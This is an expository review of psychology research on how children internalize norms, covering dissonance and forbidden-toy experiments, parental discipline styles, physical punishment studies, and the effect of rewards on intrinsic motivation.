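In the early 1980s, Lepper generalized from these experiments to the minimal sufficiency principle, which holds that adults who want children to adopt a norm should use just enough pressure to make them comply, and make it as inconspicuous as possible. A child under too little pressure does as she likes, while a child under too much complies but attributes her compliance to the pressure. Lepper applied the same reasoning to rewards for activities that children already enjoy.

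The principle is hard to apply because the right amount of pressure depends on the child, the temptation and the day. A father who says he would be annoyed if his daughter took the truck learns whether that was enough only by seeing whether she takes it. If she does, dissonance theory predicts that she will find reasons why taking it was fine, as those who cheated in Mills's study did. The principle is also hard to refute, because when a mild threat has no lasting effect, defenders of the principle can say afterwards that the threat was slightly too strong or too weak. Aronson and Carlsmith could not have said that their threats were too weak, since all the children in their study obeyed both.

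Forbidding something can also make it more attractive. Jack Brehm, another dissonance researcher, argued in the 1960s that people want an option more when someone takes it away. This could be another reason children ranked the toy higher after the man had carried it off. In 1982 Timothy Wilson and Daniel Lassiter used a severe threat to forbid preschoolers from playing with a toy they had shown little interest in. These children later played with it more than children who had not been threatened. A self-perception theorist would say that they took the threat as evidence that they had wanted the toy. On this view, severely warning children against something they had no wish to do could lead them to think they wanted to do it.

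### The 2024 replication

In the 1960s, researchers began to vary whether people felt they had a choice, as Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe in *Cognitive Dissonance*, and most later research on dissonance did not involve children, threats or payments. In the standard method, called induced compliance, everyone writes an essay against their own opinion, but the experimenter reminds only half of them that they are free to refuse. Students who feel they had no choice have an excuse for what they wrote, as the students paid $20 did, so those who feel free should change their opinion more.

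Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based their study on a 1983 experiment that found a very large effect (d = 2.40) with only ten students per group. In most of the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. The experimenter told one group that writing was up to them and had them sign a form saying so, but just told another group to start. A third group freely chose to write about other policies. The researchers published their plan in advance, and in their main analysis they kept students who refused to write or argued the wrong way, since removing them can create a false effect.

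Having a choice made almost no difference to how far students' views moved. On a nine-point scale, support for the policy rose by 1.00 point among students who had a choice and 0.97 among those who did not. The first group had clearly noticed the reminder, because they felt much freer to refuse. Support rose by 0.47 among students who wrote about something else, so arguing against their own view moved students by about half a point, whether or not they had the excuse of having no choice.

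The half-point could still be due to dissonance, if the conflict alone is enough to cause it even when people have an excuse. Students who argued for the policy reported more discomfort than those who wrote about other topics, and Vaidis and colleagues note that self-perception theory does not involve discomfort. But among students who had argued by choice, the more uncomfortable ones ended up less favourable to the policy, so the data do not show that discomfort produced the change. A simpler possibility, which Festinger and Carlsmith discussed in 1959, is that people who have to think of arguments find some of them convincing. This would not help explain the forbidden-toy results, since nobody asked those children to argue for anything.

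Other dissonance researchers questioned the test. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the no-choice group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, and may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer had changed their opinion more after arguing against it. They suggested that consent forms and website cookie notices now make people feel that everything is a choice. Sleegers and colleagues replied that researchers had counted nine earlier experiments as support for the theory, although the no-choice groups in those experiments had reported feeling even freer. They also noted that the reanalysis showed only a correlation, since students with strong views may have felt less free to refuse and also been harder to persuade.

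The critics may be right that a harsher instruction would have produced a difference. But if the theory applies to parents and children, ordinary differences in how free people feel should affect their attitudes. The replication produced a large difference in that feeling (d = 0.77), with no effect on attitudes.

The replication does not directly contradict the forbidden-toy experiments, because it varied choice rather than the size of a threat, tested adults, and measured their opinions within minutes. But it weakens the general idea that people change their attitudes when they lack an outside reason for what they did. Because the toy experiments involved so few children, that idea was the main reason to believe their results. The rest of the literature cannot make up for this, because the experiments were too small. Sleegers and colleagues reviewed 104 induced-compliance experiments and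 found a median of 13.5 people per condition. They calculate that detecting even a typical published effect in social psychology would require 86 per condition, which none of the experiments had.

In a more recent experiment, from 2012, Nobuo Masataka and Leonid Perlovsky told four-year-olds not to play with a toy. The children later ranked it lower, unless classical music had been playing while they were alone, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cognitive dissonance*. This supports the finding that children can come to think less of a toy they have been asked to leave alone. But the experiment compared music with silence, so it cannot show whether a mild threat works better than a severe one. The evidence for that still comes mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. The evidence for an immediate change in ranking comes from 22 preschoolers, and the claims that children later avoid the toy or become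 more honest each depend heavily on a single experiment.

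## Parental discipline and children's conscience, from the 1960s

The forbidden-toy experiments tested a single threat from an adult who was not the child's parent. Parents discipline the same child for years and usually say something as they do. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman thought that what parents say matters more than how much pressure they apply.

In the 1960s Hoffman divided discipline into three kinds. Power assertion uses force, threats or the withdrawal of privileges. Love withdrawal means showing disapproval by ignoring the child, sending her away or refusing to speak to her. Self-determination theorists later studied something close to it as conditional affection. Induction means explaining reasons, especially how an act affects other people. Most parents mix the three. A father who says sharply, "Give it back, he's crying because you took it," combines some power assertion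 with induction.

### Hoffman's account of induction

When the girl grabs the truck, she is thinking about the truck, not the boy who had it. Her father has to use some pressure to interrupt her, such as a firm voice or a hand on her arm. If he uses too little, she ignores him, but if he uses too much, she becomes frightened or angry and thinks about what is happening to her.

Once she is listening, the explanation directs her attention to the boy. Hoffman believed that even very young children feel some distress when they notice someone else's, so seeing the boy cry makes her uncomfortable. When her father adds that she caused it, her sympathy becomes guilt. *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* calls this empathy-based guilt because it concerns the victim and not the punishment. After many such episodes, the thought of grabbing something brings back a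 little of the guilt, which gives her a motive to hold back when nobody is watching.

The last step draws on the distinction psychologists make between memory for general facts and memory for particular events. Hoffman proposed that the girl remembers that taking toys upsets people but gradually forgets her father telling her so. When the idea comes to mind later, it seems to be her own. After a harsh punishment, by contrast, she remembers her angry father best and goes on connecting the rule with him.

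Lepper's minimal sufficiency principle also recommends light pressure, but it depends on what the child concludes about her own motives and does not require anyone to mention a victim. Hoffman's account explains more fully where the norm's content comes from. Its weakest part is the claim that the child forgets the source of the norm, which he based on general memory research rather than studies of discipline. Many adults remember which parent taught them not to lie and hold the norm just as firmly, so forgetting the source cannot be essential.

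### The first evidence on explaining

In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein published a study of several hundred seventh-graders in the Detroit area. They asked the children and some of the parents how the parents would respond to various kinds of misbehaviour. To measure conscience, they had the children finish stories about someone who had done wrong, and scored the endings for guilt. They also had classmates name the most considerate children, and teachers and mothers report whether a child accepted blame or confessed.

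Middle-class children whose mothers often used induction and seldom used power assertion did better on most of these measures. Love withdrawal had little relation to them, and the relations that did appear were more often negative, which went against the theory that Sears had tested on mothers in the 1950s. The fathers' discipline predicted very little. There was hardly any pattern among working-class children, so the best-known result in this literature is about middle-class mothers.

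In 1979, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and two colleagues studied much younger children by training sixteen mothers to record what happened whenever their toddler hurt somebody or saw somebody in distress. The toddlers who most often tried to make amends had mothers who explained the harm with strong feeling. Calm, neutral explanations showed no such link. This fits Hoffman's view that a child needs some pressure before she will listen, though with sixteen families the result could easily be chance. *Themes and Theories Revisited* reports a similar contrast in early studies of how children treated their peers, where those who had experienced assertive discipline were more domineering and those who had experienced induction were more helpful.

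Explanations meant to make children feel guilty can also hurt them. *How parents leverage guilt and pride* cites a comparison of Hong Kong Chinese and European-American families. In both groups, the more often parents used guilt, the more their adolescent children felt rejected by them, although the link was weaker in Hong Kong. A parent may in effect be withdrawing love when she dwells on how badly the child has hurt her rather than on the harm to another child, such as a boy who lost his truck.

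### Hearing the message and accepting it

By the 1990s it was clear that the same disciplinary technique worked differently with different children, parents and misdeeds. In 1994 Joan Grusec, who had earlier studied the effect of telling children they were helpful, and Jacqueline Goodnow proposed an explanation. They argued that a child internalizes a parent's message in two steps, first perceiving it accurately and then accepting it, and that either step can fail. For example, a girl whose father shouts at her for grabbing a toy truck may think he objects to noise, accept that rule, and keep grabbing things quietly.

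According to Grusec and Goodnow, children perceive a message more accurately when the parent states it clearly, repeats it, keeps it consistent and fits it to what they can understand. Some show of emotion helps, because it shows them that the matter is important. Whether a child accepts the message depends on other things. She has to think the parent's reaction fair and suited to what she did, and she needs a motive to go along, such as sympathy for the victim or closeness to the parent. She is also more likely to accept a value if she feels that she arrived at it herself, which a heavy threat makes difficult.

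The same act can help a child understand a parent's message but make the child less likely to accept it. When a father shouts, for example, what he wants is clear, but the shouting may seem unfair. This accounts for many inconsistent findings, but it also makes the model easy to defend after the fact unless researchers measure understanding and acceptance separately. In 2003, Ariel Knafo and Shalom Schwartz measured understanding by asking several hundred Israeli adolescents what values their parents wanted them to hold, and asking the parents the same. Adolescents with warm parents guessed more accurately, while those whose parents were autocratic or withdrew love guessed less accurately. This suggests that harsh methods can interfere with understanding as well as acceptance.

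Herbert and colleagues provide evidence on acceptance. They observed each parent in 102 Iowa families for 75 minutes when the child was four and a half, and scored how forcefully the parent exercised control. At eight, the children answered questions about whether they could trust and rely on that parent. Children of more forceful parents scored lower at ten and twelve on a combined measure of adopting adult values, helpfulness and responsiveness to the parent, but only if they viewed the parent less favourably. A second sample, of 200 families, showed the same pattern for mothers but not for fathers. Children who trust a parent may take a sharp command as well meant. But in the first sample the researchers measured trust more than three years after they observed the discipline, so forceful control may have caused some of the distrust that appeared to make it harmful.

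### Eager and grudging compliance

Grazyna Kochanska's studies in Iowa follow families from infancy or toddlerhood and rely mainly on observation rather than mothers' accounts. The 2001 study, which included the forbidden-shelf test, began with 108 children at 14 months and still had 101 at 45 months. Kochanska and colleagues compared two kinds of demand. In a "do" task, the mother asked the child to put away many toys scattered over the floor. The ban on touching the shelf was a "don't" task.

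Coders scored the child's behaviour every thirty seconds. They recorded committed compliance when a child moved from one pile of toys to the next without prompting, or looked at the shelf, said something like "no touch" and turned away. They recorded situational compliance when a child cooperated half-heartedly and only as long as the mother kept prompting. Most of the remaining behaviour was some form of refusal.

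| Share of scored intervals | 14 months | 22 months | 33 months | 45 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying up: committed | 14% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| Tidying up: situational | 14% | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Leaving toys alone: committed | 40% | 78% | 90% | 85% |
| Leaving toys alone: situational | 9% | 9% | 4% | 4% |

Children who were almost four still needed prompting for about half of the tidying they did. When the children were 33 and 45 months old, each mother also asked her child to finish tidying and then went into the next room for five minutes. While she was away, the children picked up toys eagerly in 20% of the scored intervals at the younger age and 26% at the older.

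Children who had complied eagerly with their mothers behaved better when they were alone, mostly on the same kind of task, but children who had complied grudgingly did not. With the forbidden toys, more grudging compliance predicted worse behaviour alone, even after the researchers allowed for the child's sex, the child's interest in the toys and how forceful the mother was. A parent therefore cannot tell from obedience alone whether a child will go on obeying when unsupervised. Piaget and the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had thought compliance was unrelated to internalization, which seems to be true only of grudging compliance.

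In the same analysis, the mother's use of force made no separate difference to how the child behaved alone, but this does not show that force is harmless. Forceful mothers tended to have children who complied less eagerly, and if force caused this, holding eagerness constant statistically would hide the harm. The families were also a narrow group of volunteers with both parents living at home, and 97% of the mothers were White.

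### Fearful and fearless children

Kochanska and her colleagues measured two aspects of temperament. Fearfulness is how readily a child becomes wary of something strange, and they tested it with a room full of odd objects and an adult who put on masks. Effortful control is the ability to suppress an impulse, which helps children keep rules when they are alone. They tested it by asking children to whisper, walk slowly along a line or keep a sweet on the tongue without chewing it.

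Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, describe a staged accident used to study guilt. An experimenter shows the child an object that is precious to her and gets the child to promise to be careful with it. The researchers have rigged the object to fall apart in the child's hands. When it does, the experimenter expresses mild regret, waits a minute, asks what happened and leaves for half a minute. She comes back with an intact copy and reassures the child. Coders score how much the child looks away, tenses up, confesses or apologizes.

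Fearful toddlers showed more of this distress, and toddlers with forceful mothers showed less. Both results held after the researchers accounted for earlier levels of guilt. A conditioned-anxiety theory would predict the first result but not the second, since firm punishment should have attached more anxiety to wrongdoing. Kochanska and Aksan think that force makes children resentful, so they blame someone else for what they have done. But a child who goes stiff and looks away may be afraid of the experimenter rather than guilty about the object. Kochanska and Aksan also consider it premature to separate guilt from shame at this age.

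Temperament also affected which kind of upbringing went with a strong conscience. Among fearful children, gentle discipline predicted good conduct when they were alone. Among fearless children, discipline of this kind mattered less, and a secure attachment to a responsive mother predicted good conduct instead. Kochanska and Aksan explain this in much the same way as Hoffman would. In their account, a quiet reprimand upsets a fearful child just enough to make her listen. It has little effect on a fearless child, and a reprimand harsh enough to affect her would mainly make her angry. She therefore needs another motive, which an affectionate relationship can supply.

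The Iowa group found this pattern more than once, including when they measured fearfulness by the electrical activity of the skin. But splitting a hundred children by temperament leaves only about fifty in each group, and effects that depend on a second factor, as this one does on temperament, often fail to replicate. Herbert and colleagues cite a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, in which 23 of 49 simple effects held up but only 8 of 37 effects that depended on a second factor. Replication by other laboratories would make the case much stronger.

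### Physical punishment, now and later

Hitting is the most disputed form of power assertion. *Corporal Punishment by Parents and Associated Child Behaviors and Experiences* (Gershoff, 2002) combined the results of 88 studies and treated immediate compliance and internalization as separate outcomes. Gershoff counted compliance as immediate only if researchers had measured it directly after the punishment. Internalization covered later compliance, guilt after misbehaving and attempts to make amends.

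Children whose parents used corporal punishment complied far more at the time (d = 1.13) but showed somewhat less internalization (d = −0.33). If nothing else differed between the groups, the average punished child would comply more on the spot than about 87% of the others, but would score higher than only about 37% of them on internalization. The compliance result came from five studies with 170 participants in total. Two of the five found less compliance, and three included only children being treated for serious behaviour problems. The internalization result came from fifteen studies with 2,285 participants, and thirteen of the studies found less internalization.

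Later analyses have weakened the finding that spanking improves compliance. That finding depends on a few small trials from the 1980s, in which mothers of defiant children aged two to six used different methods to keep them in a time-out chair. Gershoff, Goodman and colleagues (2018) report in *The Strength of the Causal Evidence Against Physical Punishment of Children* that the advantage of spanking disappears after adjusting for each group's initial compliance. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers find major flaws in the historical clinical trials*, describes a reanalysis by Leslie Atkinson and colleagues of four such trials with 68 mothers and children. It found no significant advantage for spanking over the other methods combined, which included holding the child in the chair or putting the child in a room behind a low barrier.

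Atkinson's group objected that comparing changes from before to after the discipline had exaggerated the benefits of spanking, even though those benefits had disappeared when Gershoff's group made such a comparison. Each condition had only four to nine children, so the results are highly uncertain with either method. The trials do not show that spanking works better than the alternatives, and they are too small to show that it works equally well or worse. The mothers also gave only "do" instructions, such as picking up a toy, so the trials did not test whether spanking stops a child from doing something forbidden. In *Physical punishment of children*, Heilmann, Holland and colleagues (2026) call it ineffective in the short term as well as the long term, which goes further than these experiments allow.

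### Which way the influence runs

Difficult children provoke more physical punishment, and Gershoff warned in 2002 that this might partly explain its association with low internalization. Even Kochanska's data on ordinary control show signs of this. Children who complied more eagerly at 22 months tended to have mothers who used less force at 45 months (r = −.45), whereas the mother's force at 22 months was almost unrelated to the child's compliance at 45 months (r = −.07). For every pair of ages in the study, the child's earlier behaviour predicted the mother's later force better than the reverse, although most of these differences were small. These simple correlations do not adjust for how mother and child had each behaved before, but they suggest that children also influence how their mothers discipline them.

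Researchers have tried to address this problem by following children over time and controlling for how badly they behaved at the start. *Do nonphysical punishments reduce antisocial behavior more than spanking* found seven such studies of ordinary spanking. Their results were null, mixed or small, with standardized effects of .05 to .07 (roughly comparable to correlations). The same paper applied the method to grounding, sending children to their room and even psychotherapy, and these too seemed to make children more antisocial. Therapy probably looks harmful only because troubled children get more of every kind of correction and the controls do not fully account for this.

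Larzelere, Gunnoe and colleagues (2024) combined studies of this kind in *Resolving the Contradictory Conclusions from Three Reviews of Controlled Longitudinal Studies*. According to PsyPost's *Does spanking harm child development*, spanking explained less than 1% of the differences in how children turned out. Spanking looked slightly harmful in analyses that compared children with the same starting score, and slightly helpful in analyses that compared how much each child changed. Both methods can mislead. The first tends to leave in some of the original difference between children who were spanked more and those who were spanked less. The second can mistake improvement that would have happened anyway for an effect of spanking, because parents tend to spank when behaviour is at its worst.

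Gershoff and colleagues reply that the long-term studies point towards harm much more consistently than chance or selection would produce. They cite studies that model how spanking and behaviour affect each other, none of which found that spanking improved behaviour. They also describe an analysis that matched about 12,000 American children on 38 characteristics, including their earlier behaviour. Teachers reported more aggression and disobedience one and two years later among the children whose parents had ever spanked them. Matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, but this is better evidence than the older correlations. However, it concerns behaviour problems, and researchers have tested the link between hitting and weak internalization much less carefully.

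Genes are another possible explanation. An impulsive parent may hit more and also have an impulsive child, without either causing the other. In 2004 Sara Jaffee and colleagues studied 1,116 pairs of British twins and found that genetic differences between the children accounted for part of the variation in how much their parents hit them. Largely the same genes contributed to the children's antisocial behaviour, which again suggests that children provoke some of the punishment they get. But most of the variation in hitting came from the environment.

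In 2021, Alexandra Burt and colleagues studied about a thousand pairs of twins in Michigan. Within pairs, the twin whom parents treated more harshly tended to be the more antisocial one, even when the twins were identical. Nothing that identical twins share, including genes, family income and neighbourhood, can explain a difference between them. Heilmann and colleagues cite this study as evidence that physical punishment does harm. The study is a good answer to the genetic objection, but the more antisocial twin's behaviour may have prompted the harsher treatment, perhaps after that twin fell in with different friends.

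### What counts as normal

In 1997 Kirby Deater-Deckard and Kenneth Dodge suggested that physical punishment does less harm where it is common, because children there see it as what caring parents do. This would fit Grusec and Goodnow's model, in which acceptance depends on whether the child finds the parent's reaction appropriate. Some early American studies found that spanking had a weaker or even opposite relation to behaviour problems among Black children, but larger studies later did not. Gershoff and colleagues report a combined analysis in which the association was nearly the same for White children (d = 0.27) and Black children (d = 0.28). Race is a crude measure of what a child considers normal, so these comparisons are not a very direct test of the idea.

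Comparisons between countries give more mixed results. *Family correlates of emotional and behavioral problems in Nepali school children* cites a meta-analysis in which the bad outcomes associated with physical punishment were more marked in countries where it was less accepted. But Heilmann and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 189 studies from 92 low- and middle-income countries, which found that physical punishment was associated with bad outcomes in every region of the world. Both can be true if social acceptance weakens the effect without removing it. In 2005 Jennifer Lansford and colleagues found a similar pattern when they interviewed 336 mothers and their children in six countries. Where physical discipline was more common, it was less strongly associated with aggression and anxiety, but children who received more of it were still more aggressive.

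### Do children absorb norms or work them out?

Elliot Turiel, a psychologist at Berkeley, had a more basic objection to this research. He argued from the 1970s that children construct moral norms by thinking about what happens when people hit, steal or share, rather than adopting them from their parents. For example, a child who has been hit knows that it hurts without an adult telling her.

In 1981, Judith Smetana asked preschoolers about moral offences, such as hitting, and breaches of convention, such as not sitting on the rug at story time. The children tended to think that hitting would be wrong even if the school had no rule against it, but that sitting elsewhere would be fine if there were no rule. Adults enforce both kinds of rule, so children cannot simply be learning that whatever adults punish is wrong.

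But parents do treat the two kinds differently. They are more likely to mention the victim when a child hits, and to mention rules or tidiness when she makes a mess. Audun Dahl, who has studied such conflicts in the homes of infants and toddlers, found that mothers also use a different tone of voice when a child hurts someone. Children could therefore get the distinction partly from their parents. Dahl regards parents' reactions as one source of information among several, along with the victim's tears and the child's own experience of being hurt. He thinks the term "internalization" wrongly implies that a finished norm passes from parent to child, and that the idea cannot easily explain why children so often reject what their parents tell them.

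This objection counts heavily against Freud and the behaviourists, but less against Hoffman, in whose account the parent mainly points out a victim for the child to respond to. Grusec and Goodnow also leave room for children to judge a message and reject it. A child who has reasoned her way to a norm follows it for her own reasons, and internalization need not mean more than that. The objection does limit what Kochanska's results can show. A mother may want toys left on a shelf and the floor tidied, but breaking either rule hurts nobody. Eager compliance with such requests is evidence of how children adopt a parent's rules, but perhaps not of how they come to care about harm.

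A child can also judge an act wrong without having a motive to avoid it. Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian showed in 1988 that most four-year-olds know it is wrong to steal another child's sweets, yet expect the thief to feel pleased. By about eight, most children expect the thief to feel bad. The children Turiel studied seem to understand the norm years before they expect anyone to be troubled by breaking it. If discipline has a lasting influence, it may affect how much wrongdoing matters to children more than what they think is wrong.

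## Rewards that weaken an existing interest, from 1971

Adults discipline children but also reward them with praise, sweets, gold stars and pocket money. Until about 1970 psychologists saw little risk in such rewards. Experiments had repeatedly shown that people and animals do more of whatever earns a reward, and learning theorists expected the behaviour to return to its old level once the reward stopped. Then several researchers reported that it could fall below that level if the person had already enjoyed the activity before being rewarded. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect or the undermining effect.

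If the same thing happens with good conduct, a child whose parents pay her to behave well could end up less willing to behave well than if they had never paid her. But nearly all the experiments concern people's enjoyment of puzzles, drawing and games rather than their acceptance of norms.

### Puzzles, headlines and praise

The American psychologist Edward Deci reported three experiments from his doctoral research in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico describe the experiments in detail and are frank about their faults, although they support the theory Deci later developed.

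In the first experiment, 24 students worked on Soma puzzles, in which blocks of different shapes fit together to match a picture, on three separate days. In the middle of each session the experimenter made an excuse to leave for eight minutes and said the student could carry on with the puzzles, read a magazine or do anything else. An observer secretly timed how long the student spent on the puzzles. Later researchers adopted this free-choice measure as the standard test of intrinsic motivation. On the second day Deci paid half the students $1 for each puzzle they solved, and on the third he told them the money had run out.

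After the payments ended, the paid students' interest fell compared with that of the unpaid students, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 12 students in each group, the study had only about a one in seven chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4, roughly what later reviews estimate. The timing of the break was also a problem, because students who expected more puzzles afterwards may have used it to practise.

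When other researchers later repeated the experiment, again with 24 undergraduates, they did not find the effect. Both groups spent less time on the puzzles as the sessions went on, and individual students varied greatly. A replication of that size could easily miss a real effect, so the effect remains about as uncertain as it was after Deci's experiment.

In his second experiment, Deci paid one team of four headline writers at a college newspaper 50 cents a headline for three weeks and paid another team nothing. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster while the paid team hardly improved. Deci treated speed as a sign of motivation, although a writer who enjoys writing headlines might well spend longer on each one. With only two teams, any other difference between them could also explain the result.

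The third experiment repeated the puzzle procedure with praise instead of money. Students who were told that they had done very well, or were doing well on a hard puzzle, stayed interested, while the other students became less interested. Deci therefore did not conclude that all rewards reduce interest.

### The Good Player award

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a better-controlled experiment in 1973. They put felt-tip pens and drawing paper in the classrooms of a nursery school at Stanford and secretly watched who used them. They then tested 51 children aged three to five who had shown an interest in drawing, dividing them at random into three groups.

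Each child went to a separate room to draw for a few minutes. The experimenter showed some children a "Good Player" award, a card with a gold star and a ribbon, and asked whether they would like to win one by drawing. Others drew without hearing about the award but received the same card as a surprise afterwards. The remaining children neither expected nor received anything. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out again during free play, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded who used them.

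Children who had drawn to win the award now spent about 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who had received no award and 18.1% for those who had received one as a surprise. According to Greene, Sternberg and Lepper (1976), in *Overjustification in a Token Economy*, the three groups had been equally interested at the start, and only the children who had expected the award drew significantly less than before.

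The surprise award was the most useful part of the design. The children who received it got the same card as those who expected one, so the award itself cannot have put anyone off drawing. Knowing about it while they drew made the difference. The researchers had chosen unusually keen children, whose interest might have declined towards the average anyway, but this applied equally to all three groups. The classroom was also not the room where the children had won the award, so they had less reason to think drawing there might earn another.

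Judges who did not know the children's groups rated the pictures drawn for the award as poorer than the others. The children drawing for the award may have hurried to finish. The experiment covered one activity at one university nursery, with fewer than twenty children in each group, and measured their interest only once after the award.

### Control and information

Deci explained his results with cognitive evaluation theory, which he and Richard Ryan set out fully in 1980. It builds on two earlier ideas about why people play, explore and solve puzzles without pay. Robert White argued in 1959 that people need to feel capable of affecting the world around them. In 1968 Richard de Charms added that they like to feel they are the "origin" of their own actions, and dislike feeling like a "pawn" moved by someone else.

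In this theory, a reward can weaken interest if it feels like control. A student paid a dollar for each puzzle he solves begins to see the money as his reason for solving them, and the activity becomes less satisfying because it no longer seems to be his own choice. But a reward can also strengthen interest by giving him information. If he receives it only for good work, he learns that he is good at puzzles, which makes them more satisfying. His interest afterwards depends on which effect was stronger.

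The theory predicts that payment for merely doing a task will reduce interest most clearly, because it controls people without giving them any information about their ability. A prize for doing well also controls people, but it is evidence of their competence, which should offset some of the loss of interest. Payment for turning up, whatever the person then does, should have little effect, as should an unexpected reward. Praise should usually increase interest. In experiments published in 1972, Deci found that paying students just for attending did not reduce the time they later spent on puzzles. In 1983 Ryan and two colleagues reported that praise increased interest only when the experimenter gave it as information about how well someone had done, not when it pressured them.

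However, a theory with two opposing forces can fit almost any result if researchers decide afterwards which force was stronger. In one of the 1972 experiments, praise increased interest among men but not among women. Deci could suggest that women had found the praise more controlling, but to show that this was the reason, he needed a separate measure of how controlling it felt.

Lepper and his colleagues preferred an explanation based on Bem's theory of self-perception. A girl who sees herself drawing to win a card concludes that she draws for cards. If the card comes as a surprise, she cannot have drawn to win it. Both theories explain the nursery-school result, but they differ over whether the reward changes the child's belief about why she draws or makes her enjoy drawing less because she feels controlled.

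If rewards change people's beliefs about their own interest, as the self-perception account holds, people should report less interest after a reward as well as spend less time on the activity. The later reviews found that rewards reduce reported interest much less than time spent. This counts against the account, but not decisively, because most people rate an interesting puzzle highly whether or not they were rewarded, which leaves little room for a questionnaire to detect a difference.

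### Boredom, contrast and waiting to be paid

Behaviourists thought they could explain these results without referring to feelings of control or beliefs about motives. One possibility was satiation. Rewards make people do more of an activity, so they may have had enough of it by the time the reward stops. This could explain the results for Deci's paid students, but hardly those from the nursery school, where children in all three groups drew for the same few minutes.

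Another explanation was contrast. Someone who has been earning a dollar for each puzzle may find an unpaid puzzle disappointing by comparison, even though he enjoys puzzles as much as ever. Bardach and Murayama (2025), in *The role of rewards in motivation*, note that some researchers still favour this account. If it is right, the drop in interest should be short-lived, because the disappointment wears off. They also cite 2017 research by Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky, in which people offered a temporary reward did considerably more of the task in total, counting the time before and after the reward ended. But the nursery-school children still drew less one to two weeks after a single award, and that seems a long time for disappointment to last in a three-year-old.

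A person might also hold back from an activity in the hope of being paid for it again. Greene and colleagues accept that people learn from a reward whether more are likely, and argue that a fair test must take place where nobody expects a reward. The nursery school met this condition better than experiments that measure interest in the same room, minutes after the last payment.

Behaviourists also objected that teachers who use rewards give them for weeks, not just once. In a token economy, for example, pupils earn points for good work and exchange them for prizes. Greene and colleagues tested such a system on 44 pupils aged about nine to eleven at a school that already gave out certificates and trophies for mathematics. For 13 school days the children chose freely among four mathematical activities. Then the researchers gave 33 of them credit towards their certificates for time spent on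 two of the activities. For each child, these were the two the child had liked most, the two the child had liked least, or two the child picked. The other 11 children got credit for all four activities.

While the credit lasted, the children spent more time on the two activities that earned it. Afterwards, two of the three groups spent less time on those activities than the comparison children did. The comparison children had also lost a reward, so general disappointment cannot explain the difference. The researchers meant the comparison group to rule out boredom too, but it did so only partly, because the other children had spent longer on their two activities and may have tired of them. Each group had only 11 children.

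Experimenters trained in the behaviourist tradition have often failed to find the effect. In 1975 B. D. Feingold and Michael Mahoney rewarded five children for a play activity and found that they did more of it afterwards. The study had no unrewarded group, so nobody knows how much the children would have played without rewards. Vollmer and Peters (2014), in *Evaluations of the Overjustification Effect*, gave people tangible rewards for leisure activities they liked, and their first study did not support the overjustification hypothesis. Carreau (2018) points out that behaviourists and cognitive psychologists use different methods, and in particular give people different amounts of reward before testing for the effect. Conflicting results are therefore weak evidence that either side is wrong.

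In 2010, Kou Murayama and colleagues looked for the effect in the brain. People in Japan lay in a scanner and played a game in which they had to stop a stopwatch at the right moment. Half knew they would earn money for each success, and the rest received a similar sum as a surprise. When the researchers left them alone, those who had played for money chose the game less than the others did. In a second session, without payment, they also showed less activity in brain regions that respond to reward. Ryan and colleagues think this illustrates cognitive evaluation theory, but contrast would also produce this result, since success without money is less rewarding to someone who has learned to expect it.

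Murayama, Kitagami and colleagues (2016), in *People's naiveté about how extrinsic rewards influence intrinsic motivation*, described the same experiment to 259 Japanese students and 130 American adults and asked them to predict what people would do when left alone. Among the students, 56% thought the paid group would play more, and only 26% correctly predicted that it would play less. Among the Americans, the figures were 69% and 14%. Those who were wrong were more confident than those who were right. These mistaken predictions may help explain why parents and managers rely so much on rewards. They also make it less likely that participants in these experiments were simply doing what they thought the experimenter expected.

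### Why the reviews reached opposite conclusions

By the 1990s researchers had run about a hundred experiments, and reviewers disagreed about what they showed. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce, at the University of Alberta, published a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. They found no overall harm from rewards and concluded that the undermining effect was minor and mattered little for schools. They found harm when people were offered a tangible reward merely for doing a task, but thought teachers could easily avoid this. In 1996 Cameron and Robert Eisenberger called the general belief that rewards harm motivation a myth.

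Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan objected that the 1994 analysis contained mistaken figures and put experiments in the wrong categories. In 1999 they published their own analysis of 128 studies, *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, and concluded that most tangible rewards reduce later interest. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect.

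The newest of these reviews is a doctoral thesis from the University of Turku in Finland, *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023). It combined 142 randomized laboratory experiments from 125 articles. The table compares the thesis with the 1999 review. A negative d means that people who received the reward showed less interest afterwards than people who did not.

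| Type of reward | Free choice: Deci and colleagues | Free choice: Lehtivuori | Stated interest: Deci and colleagues | Stated interest: Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or other positive feedback | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Surprise reward | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Reward that does not depend on the task | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
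| Reward for doing the task | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Reward for finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.17 | no clear effect |
| Reward for doing the task well | −0.28 | −0.24 | no clear effect | 0.11 |

The two reviews agree closely, partly because they use many of the same experiments. A d of −0.40 is a moderate effect. It is large enough to matter to a teacher with a whole class, but many children would not show it.

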